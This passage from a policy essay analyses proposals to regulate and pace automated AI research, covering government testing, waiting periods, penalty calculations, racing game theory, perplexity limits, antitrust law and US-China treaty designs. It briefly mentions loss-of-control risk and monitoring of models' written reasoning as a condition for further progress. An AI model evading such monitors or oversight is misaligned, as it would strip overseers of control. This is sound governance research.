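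2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for risks from biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government could block public releases, internal deployment and frontier training.
3. Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period.
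5. The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

These powers go well beyond what he proposed in June. That proposal was based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests and certifies aircraft, and would have let the government block or reverse a model's deployment. Testers would have looked at automated research mainly because it could accelerate the other risks. The power to block internal use and training is much stronger because it could stop a company from using an unsafe model to build the next one, which a ban on sale would not do.

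Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that Amodei also wants auditors to run simulated attacks to test how well a company protects its model weights.

The fifth principle is the hardest to turn into law. Capping the pace of a whole industry requires an agreed way to measure it, and METR's estimate for Anthropic alone varied widely with its assumptions. Legislators would also have to decide which company must slow down when the industry moves too fast. A rule applied to each model separately, like Amodei's idea of blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards, avoids both problems. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar a few hours later. The agreement is encouraging, but both companies leave it to others to define a sufficient improvement.

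thezvi supports the principles but doubts that the first two would have much effect by themselves. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find difficult to game, and notes that the major developers already test their models before release. This criticism seems right for a law that only requires a report or a test. It applies less to one that lets a regulator reject the report and keep the model out of use until the company has fixed it.

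Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Liccardo, a member of the House, proposes nearly the opposite in *AI doesn't need a regulator, it needs a referee*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, would define best practice for each category of risk. Models that met it would be protected from liability under state law for that category. CAISI would raise the standard as the industry improved.

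Offering companies protection from lawsuits would probably do little to enforce rules on automated research, though the reward appeals to companies that fear being sued and doesn't require fines. A company that skips a waiting period may harm nobody for months, and any later harm would be hard to trace to the missed wait. The reward also depends on how good the model is, while a waiting period is about what staff do with it.

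### Regular reports on automation

ARI's blueprint would let the government track how far automation has gone. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports, based on metrics that an auditor can check, including how much human oversight remains. They would report material changes within four business days. The government would publish only an annual summary that combines the companies' figures.

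The quick reports matter more as research speeds up. At twice the old pace, a company makes six months' worth of progress in a quarter, and at five times the pace it makes 15 months' worth. By the time a quarterly report arrived, the company could be several models ahead. But a company would have a reason to decide that no change was material, so a law should list some changes that always are. Sensible examples would be a new model approved for research, a human approval step removed, or a rise of ten percentage points in the share of research that AI leads.

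The blueprint covers developers that have trained or started training a model using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (the basic calculations that chips perform) and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It counts internal use as deployment. The computing threshold will weaken as algorithms improve. If they keep improving at their recent rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need an eighth as many in two years. ARI therefore wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

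Each developer's framework would have to cover five areas of risk, including automated research, and state the thresholds at which the company must act. Under the blueprint, the regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and could not later accept a lower margin of safety. This would prevent a company from loosening a threshold as its models approached it, as Anthropic has repeatedly done.

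Government examiners would check both whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private verifiers could join them once the government had certified that enough qualified ones existed, but the government would still do part of the work and make all decisions with binding consequences. The arrangement borrows from the Federal Reserve, which keeps standing teams to supervise the largest banks, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the private firms that audit listed companies. This is a middle course between leaving checks to organisations that a company picks for itself and having officials do them all.

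In an emergency, senior officials could order a company to stop development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To uphold it, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. That is a reasonable standard for such a drastic power, but breaking a waiting period would rarely meet it, so rules on automated research would need a more routine remedy. ARI provides one by requiring frameworks to include their own conditions for stopping, and by halting further work when the company and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate.

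The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so a law passed in 2027 would run until 2036. The Institute for Progress cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If that is even roughly right, the law would have to keep working as companies' staff went from doing most of the research to doing almost none of it.

### Preparing to pace

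In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP's plan is more cautious. IFP found fairly good evidence that companies are automating their research, but much less clear evidence on how much this will accelerate progress, so its 23 recommendations are meant to be useful even if progress doesn't accelerate.

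Several of the recommendations would give the government information it currently lacks. Congress would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research and to report incidents, and it would protect whistleblowers. CAISI would get at least $84 million a year, write guidelines for handling rapid improvements in capability, and advise senior officials directly. It would also lead a consortium with industry to build technology for verifying how companies use their chips, including a data centre whose workloads outsiders could fully check. Other recommendations concern resilience to cyber and biological attacks, chip exports and electricity supply.

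| | Amodei's principles | ARI's blueprint | IFP's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | Waiting period; risk assessment before training or internal use | Required part of every framework; quarterly and four-day reports | Transparency law; CAISI guidelines |
| Who checks | Agencies or licensed testers; embedded evaluators | Government examiners, later joined by private verifiers | CAISI, with more money and better tools |
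| Power to stop a company | Block training, internal use or release | Stopping rules in frameworks; emergency orders with court review | None yet; the measures are preparatory |

These plans are partly stages of a single plan. A government would need something like ARI's reports and IFP's better-funded agency before it could use Amodei's blocking power well. However, IFP's caution is risky, because if automation moves as fast as IFP's own evidence suggests it might, the government could know exactly what was happening and have no authority to act on it.

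### How large a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will keep a rule if p × F > G, where p is the chance of being caught, F is the fine and G is what the company would gain by breaking the rule.

Suppose that breaking a rule gives a company a six-week lead over its rivals, and that the lead is worth $1 billion. (The amounts in this example are assumptions, not estimates.) A $1 million fine would not deter the company even if inspectors caught every breach, because it would take back only a thousandth of the gain. If the maximum fine were instead 3% of annual revenue, a company with revenue of $65 billion could be fined $1.95 billion. With a fine that large, the company would lose money on average by breaking the rule if the chance of detection were above about 51% (1/1.95).

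| Chance of detection | Smallest fine that deters | Share of $65 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 billion | 1.5% |
| 95% | $1.05 billion | 1.6% |
| 50% | $2 billion | 3.1% |
| 25% | $4 billion | 6.2% |
| 10% | $10 billion | 15.4% |

Better inspection therefore allows a government to deter breaches with a smaller fine. If an embedded evaluator's random checks had a 95% chance of catching a breach, as in the earlier example, a fine of 1.6% of revenue would be enough. If the government instead relied on a whistleblower who came forward one time in ten, the fine would have to be nearly ten times as large. These chances must include proving the breach and collecting the fine, so a company with good lawyers would lower them.

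Smaller restrictions are much easier to enforce. On the earlier assumptions, a 14-day wait sets a company back by about 2.8 days of progress. If a lead's value is proportional to its length, a company that breaks the wait gains $67 million (2.8/42 of $1 billion), and the 3% fine would deter it at any detection rate above about 3.4%. A flat fine of $1 million would still be far too small, unless the law counted each improper session as a separate violation, so that a hundred proven sessions would cost the company $100 million.

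Fines capped at a share of revenue can be too small for a new developer with a very capable model. If its revenue were $1 billion, it would pay at most $30 million under the 3% rule. The maximum could instead be a fixed sum or a share of revenue, whichever is larger.

Lost time may be a better penalty than a fine for a company that cares more about its competitive position than about money. If a company gained six weeks by breaking a rule and had a 50% chance of being caught, an order to stop the relevant research for more than 12 weeks would remove the expected gain. The order would also put its rivals back where they would have been. But stopping research is a serious intervention, and regulators with this power may hesitate to use it.

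The calculation leaves out reputation, personal conscience and fear of an accident, all of which make companies more likely to comply. It also leaves out the possibility that one burst of automated research puts a company permanently ahead. If its leaders believed that, G could be larger than the value of the whole company today. No fine would then be big enough to deter them, and only the power to block the work in advance would help.

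### The case against enforcement

#### Capture by incumbents

Many people suspect that Anthropic's proposals would mainly help Anthropic. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside the company. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece in Hot Air, argues that the likely auditors belong to the same movement as Anthropic, so mandatory audits would give the company's allies power over its competitors.

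A law could reduce this danger while keeping audits. ARI would start with government examiners and later have private verifiers take over some of the work. Two verifiers would then examine each developer in each area of risk, and the government would assign one of them. ARI's thresholds would also exempt small companies, which could least afford the paperwork. Among the few companies above the thresholds, fixed compliance costs would still burden the richest least.

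Critics on the other side think the proposals ask too little of the companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Objections from both sides don't prove that the proposals are about right, but a rule that restricts Anthropic's own research would probably help Anthropic only if it hurt rivals more. A flat waiting period might do that, since a company that is behind could need its newest model more to catch up. Legislators should ask for evidence on whether it would before they adopt one.

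#### Regulators who know too little

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, so regulation can be both burdensome and ineffective. This is a serious problem in AI, where most of the experts work for the companies. The $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI would help a lot, but it is close to the $71 million in commitments that METR alone raised in six months. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in $84 million in about 11 hours.

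Some rules take more expertise to enforce than others. An official without deep knowledge of machine learning can confirm from access logs that nobody used a model for 14 days, but judging whether a safety case is convincing is much harder. The government therefore has good reason to begin with simple rules that inspectors can check, and to leave the harder judgements until it has hired people who can make them. To hire them, ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory.

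Governments also have a reason not to wait for perfect expertise. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, whose organisation wants audits for all frontier developers, as saying that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. An agency that starts in two years may find the work harder to learn than one that starts now.

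#### Abuse of power

A government that can block a model can use that power to punish a company for its politics or demand favours before approving a model. One of IFP's criteria for any new policy is avoiding an apparatus that is likely to be misused. Amodei wanted the June version of the blocking power limited to four specific risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

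ARI reports that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases of frontier models, on criteria it has not specified. If so, the choice in the United States is between a power to block releases that has written limits and one that has none. A statute could require the government to publish its reasons, meet a deadline for each decision and allow appeals to a court. The risk of abuse therefore seems to be a better argument for careful drafting than for having no law. Careful drafting would avoid vague standards such as "unacceptable risk", which would let an official reach almost any decision.

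#### Foreign rivals

A national law binds only companies in that country's jurisdiction. Amodei would respond by stopping shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, blocking Chinese developers' remote access to data centres, protecting weights and algorithmic secrets, and cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. He thinks these measures would let democracies build AI more slowly and still stay ahead.

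The controls would help, and the proposed waiting periods appear to fit within the current American lead. But the argument depends on the controls working. If they are evaded, an enforced rule does more harm than a voluntary one, because an American company could not drop it when a Chinese rival caught up. The law could let an official suspend a speed limit on published evidence that the lead had fallen below a stated number of months. Letting each company make that judgement would recreate the exception that already weakens voluntary policies.

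#### Vaguer promises

If breaking a promise becomes illegal, companies will promise less, as their lawyers would advise. Anthropic's separate document for SB 53 may be an early example. If a law enforced only what companies had written for themselves, their policies could easily end up full of "aims" and "targets", with no commitments to enforce.

Minimum content requirements deal with the worst of this, because a company can't make a legal requirement vaguer by rewording its policy. But companies may still hide their best practices. Under ARI's plan, a developer that demonstrates a stronger measure could prompt the government to require it of everyone in the next round. That would be good for safety if the developer went ahead, but a developer that dislikes being held to its own experiments would have a reason not to demonstrate the measure. Anthropic, for example, would probably have been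 slower to announce its 14-day wait if 14 days had immediately become the legal minimum. A law could let companies test new safeguards for a year before the regulator considered making them compulsory.

#### Laws that arrive too late

Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from writing most of a company's code to running its research. A law that fixed today's measures in detail would soon be out of date. Congress could instead write the duties and penalties into the statute and let a regulator update the thresholds, although this would give more discretion to officials whose expertise and fairness are in doubt.

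Delay could also lead to worse laws. IFP fears that if the risks materialise before Congress acts, the public will demand crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. Voters already passed over 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in November, according to Crowell & Moring. Such restrictions would slow helpful uses of AI along with dangerous ones, and wouldn't stop a company from using the chips it already has for automated research. Developers could adopt common rules sooner than Congress can, if antitrust law lets them.

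## Agreements between AI developers

In the two-company game, each company races because holding back alone earns it nothing. A conditional commitment, in which a company promises to hold back only while named rivals verifiably do the same, changes that. If both companies sign one, both hold back and each gets 3. If only one signs, its condition isn't met, so both race and each gets 1. A company therefore never loses by signing, unless its rival would hold back regardless of what the company did. A company that signed and then raced in secret would still get 4, but only until its rival noticed and started racing too.

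The heads of two leading developers have said they would like such a deal. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 if he would advocate a pause that every competitor joined and answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Yet in November, months after Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down or pause, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The other two, AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, would apply even if every rival agreed to pause. The offer to slow down presumably still stands, but the offer to pause looks weaker than it did in June.

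### What a deal has to specify

Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). The signatories also need a measure that means the same thing at every company. Rules about conduct, such as a waiting period, meet this need better than limits on the acceleration factor, because that factor depends on each company's benchmarks and baseline.

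Breaches have to be detected quickly. Suppose the game's payoffs are monthly and the agreement ends on a known date. A company that cheats gains 1 a month until its rival notices, then loses 2 a month until the end. If detection takes three months, cheating brings a net gain once fewer than four and a half months remain. If an embedded evaluator reports a breach within a week, cheating brings a net gain only in the last week and a half. The rival can work this out too and may quit first, so it seems safer to end the agreement when the signatories reach a stated level of safety than on a fixed date.

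If the only response to a breach is for everyone to race, one minor violation could end the agreement, and companies might overlook violations to preserve it. The agreement should therefore impose a smaller penalty first.

Under a simple agreement, each company might keep new frontier models out of capabilities research for 60 days, as long as every other named company does the same. Evaluators would report on compliance every week. A company that broke the 60-day wait would have to restart it and add 30 days. If it refused, the others could drop the rule after two weeks' notice.

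### When one developer refuses

A single company outside the agreement can undo all of this. If a third company races while A and B hold back, A and B are each in the position of a company that held back alone, so both would rather race.

How soon that happens depends on how far behind the outsider is and how much the signatories slow down. Suppose the signatories are six months ahead of an outsider that works at full speed. If they work at 80% of full speed, the outsider catches up in two and a half years (6/0.2 = 30 months). If they work at half speed, it takes a year, and if they stop, it takes six months. Catching up would probably take somewhat longer in practice, because the outsider would have less to copy.

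Requiring every frontier developer to sign gives each one a veto. An agreement among the leaders could start sooner, but it should state how close a developer outside it may come before the signatories can speed up. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. If he is right, an agreement between the two might be enough to start, though it would look more like a private deal between the market leaders.

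### How trust and transparency affect a race

Fudenberg and Koh model how far two companies push a dangerous technology before they stop. Each advances at the same steady speed until it decides to stop for good. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Only development is dangerous, so companies that have stopped can safely keep selling what they have built.

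Early in the race, a company can be better off continuing whatever its rival does. Later, each company would rather stop if its rival stops too. This shift happens when the rate of disaster risk, λ, reaches the proportional growth in profits from going further, which is the derivative of log π with respect to the company's own technology (π is profit). For example, if another month of development would raise all future profits by 3%, a company would continue at a 2% monthly risk of disaster, but at 4% it would stop if it expected its rival to stop too.

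If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point, because either can stop there knowing that the other will then no longer want to continue. Stopping there may still be too late for everyone else, because the companies in the model consider only their own lost profits.

If a company learns late that the other has stopped, the outcome can be much worse. With very slow detection, both companies may never stop racing, which makes disaster certain. With fast enough detection, they always stop eventually, but each would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Under some further assumptions, the expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average detection delay.

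The companies may also fear that a rival will never stop, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of trust:

- If trust is low, both companies always race until disaster strikes.
- At intermediate levels, the companies may both stop at once or both race to disaster, and neither could do better by changing course alone.
- If trust is high, two rational companies will almost certainly stop. The chance that they never do falls roughly with the square of the odds each puts on the other being rational, so doubling those odds would cut it to about a quarter.

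In the middle range, more transparency can do harm. When news travels faster, a company loses less by waiting to see its rival stop first, so both may wait. Only when detection is faster still does stopping at once become stable again. An agreement could weaken this temptation by penalising whichever company stops late. Clark, in *Import AI 468*, draws the lesson "trust, but verify" and sees parallels with nuclear arms control. (Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a party to any such agreement.)

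The companies in this model can't slow down or restart, and they agree about the risk. Real developers disagree about it, so one might continue past the point where another would stop. The model therefore can't be used to determine how much trust is enough. It suggests that inspection alone may not produce a slowdown, and that companies also need evidence that their rivals are willing to stop. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delayed training run are useful evidence of this, because each company gave something up.

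A second model is closer to pacing, because the companies choose how fast to go. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), safety improves at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes more likely the further the best AI system gets ahead of safety. Only racing is stable when the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and the companies' profits are all low, only pacing is stable when all three are high, and either can happen in between. Faster safety research presumably helps because a company that keeps pace with it has to slow down less. Pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a time before deployment, and an agreement that covered only released models would not solve that problem.

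### Four proposals in five months

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on all developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

Employees of AI companies signed a brief text, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories wanted governments and companies to have the tools to slow down if they needed to, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. The text did not call for a stop or a pause.

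Amodei, Pachocki and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind signed the letter, but the signatories disagreed about what should follow. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter is therefore good evidence of concern inside the companies but weak evidence of support for any particular agreement.

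Amodei gave the idea more structure in September. His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

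The first step would make promises under the second easier to verify. In Holland & Knight's example of the second step, a developer would have to meet agreed alignment standards before going further if its model could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate. Companies could also limit training compute, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI.

Amodei thought some of this would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. According to ABC News, Altman said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. A company can adopt its own safeguards without either, but it is less clear that companies can agree on a joint limit that way. By 30 November, Amodei was describing the second step as a joint task for governments and industry.

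Pachocki came closer to proposing a specific limit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reports that in early September he wanted voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards. On 22 November he proposed shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone for this, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, is a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning. Further limits would follow the first. Pachocki fears that AI could produce many rapid advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and doubts that it will speed up monitoring work enough to keep up.

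Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, with new safeguards before each successive threshold. Business Standard reports that OpenAI also called for common standards, so that companies that spend longer on testing and security don't fall behind faster rivals. OpenAI said its own September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Developers could not yet apply the proposed thresholds because there is no agreed measure of how far a system exceeds human abilities, though Pachocki has suggested something to measure.

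### Could perplexity be a common limit?

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss. An average loss of 2.0 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 7.4 tokens. A loss of 1.9 gives about 6.7. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

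OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the company's models' scores as log-perplexity, or average loss. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The paper reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared at scores below 0.8. At about 0.76, a model began answering long-standing mathematical questions. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know which.

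This is the best argument for the measure, because a limit on perplexity could hold back dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for. The limit also works the same way however much of the research AI did, which avoids arguments about how much of an acceleration is due to AI. But it has several problems, some of which Pachocki acknowledges.

Perplexity covers only the first stage of training. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in that time came from later training and reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed that progress, and a company that reached the limit could put its computing power into RL instead.

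Companies also use different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 250 nats. If one tokeniser produces 250 tokens and the other 200, the average losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25, and the perplexities are about 2.7 and 3.5. If a shared limit applied to any model whose loss per token fell below 1.1, it would cover the first model but not the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the discrepancy, since both models then score 0.25.

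Agreeing on the test text is harder. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI used a held-out snapshot of its own code, which may be less familiar to other companies' models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider different labs' scores directly comparable. Developers would need a common test set that includes ordinary writing and scientific text as well as code.

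A model that has seen the test text during training will predict it too well. On most benchmarks a inflated score makes the company look better, but here it would bring the company closer to a restriction. The company would therefore be more tempted to lower its score than to raise it, perhaps by removing text like the test from the training data or submitting a weaker copy of the model. An evaluator could keep the test text secret, replace it regularly, and run the test on the same copy that the company uses for further training.

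Setting later limits would be difficult too, because some text is impossible to predict and nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the lowest possible loss were 0.6, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Equally spaced limits would therefore allow a larger improvement at each step.

Perplexity seems useful as one trigger in an agreement, alongside tests of what the finished model can do, but it is too narrow to be the only one. Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date, so companies could endorse the idea without giving anything up.

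### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements to restrict output are usually in this group, because competitors that jointly produce less can charge more. In a joint pause, competitors promise not to develop or release certain products for a while, so a court could treat it the same way.

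Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to explain how the legal risk depends on the design. In it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on that model, and the other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. Work resumes when defined safety thresholds are met. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. A signed contract between the companies is much riskier. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

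The features that make a conditional commitment effective, such as verification and penalties for defection, also make it easier to prove that an agreement exists. A company that publicly offers to slow down if others do still faces some legal risk even without a contract, because courts can infer an agreement from companies' conduct.

Good motives may not protect developers either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from states that need not follow federal policy.

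A shared waiting period on internal research would probably be easier to defend legally than a pause in releases, because the companies could keep selling their new models. It could still look like an agreement to slow innovation, which Holland & Knight also lists as a concern. The firm contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timeline. The joint investment is legally safer but doesn't limit how fast any company moves.

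The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research but doesn't exempt anyone from antitrust law. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research ventures, and it limits damages to actual rather than triple damages if the venture notifies the government in time. Developers could use it to build shared tests or study alignment together. But its definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, as a pacing agreement would.

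The government could reduce the risk in several ways:

| Route | What it would add | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | A statement of when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a slowdown | Courts, states and private plaintiffs could disagree |
| Review letter | The Justice Department's view on whether it now intends to challenge a specific agreement | The department could change its mind, and others could still sue |
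| Government-set standard | A common limit that each company can adopt without a deal with its rivals | Companies could ignore it unless a law made it binding |
| Statute | A legal duty to slow down, or an exemption that courts must apply | Congress would have to pass it |

Antitrust guidelines may be the first of these to arrive. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors in February 2026, and several respondents asked them to protect AI safety work. The Mercatus Center told the agencies that the central question is whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A pacing agreement would do badly on that test unless the agencies counted avoided disasters as a benefit to consumers.

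Informal encouragement from officials would not protect AI developers from antitrust liability. In its 1940 *Socony-Vacuum* decision, the Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval would not have given oil companies immunity. Altman has cited the White House Accord as a reason to discuss perplexity, but the companies should not treat the accord as permission to agree on a limit.

A government standard seems the most practical route. Companies could give their evidence to an agency, which would choose the limit, and each company would then adopt it independently. This would also keep sensitive information from rivals. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. He also considers it the least likely in the near term.

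### The cartel objection

Some people see self-interest in the proposals. Alberto mentions readers who took Amodei's September essay for marketing before Anthropic's stock-market listing. He also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". The suspicion is economically plausible, and antitrust law is strict because of such risks. Training frontier models is expensive, so leading companies that all agree to train less could save money without falling behind each other. Customers would get worse products than they would under competition, and newcomers might have to follow rules written by the companies they were trying to overtake.

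Felstead wants the law to allow safety agreements between AI developers, but he accepts that there is good reason to be sceptical of deals between competitors. He would protect only a narrow mechanism, with conditions that stop developers from using it as a cover for ordinary collusion. Sensible conditions would be that developers keep prices, customers and release plans out of the discussions, publish the terms, and let any developer join.

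How reasonable it is to suspect a cartel also depends on the type of limit. Suspicion is more reasonable with an equal speed limit, which protects the leader by keeping companies in the same order. A ceiling on capability, like Pachocki's, stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, so it would be a strange choice for a leader that wanted a cartel. But a leader could benefit from a ceiling just above its own best model, because no rival could overtake it. That is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the ceiling.

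## Treaties between states

Neither an agreement between American developers nor an American law binds developers in China. The delay caused by limits on automated research therefore can't exceed the American lead, which ChinaTalk put at six to seven months. If a treaty held both countries to the same limit, neither would lose ground to the other, and a slowdown could last for the years that Lifland thinks safety requires. The AI company staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July asked for international tools for much the same reason.

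A treaty binds governments, and each government still has to make its own companies comply. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, and Congress would usually then have to pass a law before officials could inspect a data centre or fine its owner. That law can weaken the treaty. The statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. A president could avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, but a successor could easily abandon it, and fines would still need a basis in law. Each country would also need a regulator, because without one the treaty would be little more than a voluntary commitment by governments.

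### Three designs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic if anyone builds it soon, has drafted the strictest of the three, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt all work that advances general AI capabilities. A coalition led by the US and China would keep the halt in place until development could proceed safely, which might take decades. MIRI would not wait for a warning sign, because it thinks nobody knows where the point of no return is.

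Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a scenario in which the two governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but allow a lot of progress first. According to a short summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI scales up rapidly in the early 2030s. Scaling then pauses in the middle of the decade, once models reach the level of a human genius, to give alignment research time.

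The third design is a conditional treaty, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends after reviewing earlier proposals. Developers could keep building larger models under supervision until a government safety institute judged the risk unacceptable. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* argues that this solves the problem of when to restrict development, because the restrictions apply only when serious threats such as loss of control get too close.

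| | MIRI's halt | Plan A | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None, because the halt starts with the agreement | Joint regulation starts with the agreement; a pause follows at the level of a human genius | A compute threshold triggers audits; a finding of unacceptable risk triggers a pause |
| Compute limits | Monitoring above 10^22 operations; no post-training above 10^23; no training at all above 10^24; at most 16 H100-equivalent chips at an unmonitored site | About 98.5% of chips tracked at audited sites | Safety institutes set and revise the threshold |
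| Research | Bans on listed kinds of research | Each side sees the other's AI research | No separate limits |
| Verification | Chip inventories, declared data centres, challenge inspections, interviews, embedded auditors | Audited data centres and hardware that lets each side check the other | Chip sales, customs and financial data, remote sensing, inspections |
| Penalties | Each state punishes its own researchers; states outside may face sanctions and visa bans | Each state regulates its own companies; chips built after the deal are at risk if it collapses | Left to each state |
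| Way out | The halt ends when development can proceed safely | If the deal fails, the rivals destroy the new chips | A pause lasts while the risk is unacceptable; no withdrawal clause |

#### MIRI's numbers

The limits of 10^22 and 10^24 operations come from MIRI's agreement. MIRI's *Summary* adds the limit on post-training, which follows pre-training and includes RL. The 10^24 limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which ARI's blueprint would start to regulate a developer.

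A rough calculation shows how the limits relate to each other. An H100, the Nvidia chip that MIRI uses as its unit, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need 18 days to do 10^22 operations and five years to do 10^24. A government could hide a hundred such sites for about $50 million and reach 10^24 operations in 18 days if the sites worked together perfectly. In practice, slow connections between them would greatly reduce their speed.

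Better algorithms are a bigger problem, as they are for ARI's threshold. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps halving every eight months, as it has recently, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will fit under the 10^24 cap in about four and a half years (log₂100, or about 6.6, halvings). It would probably take longer, because some algorithmic progress depends on large experiments that the cap would also stop. Still, a halt that may have to last for decades can't rely on a fixed cap, so MIRI has good reason to propose restricting research as well.

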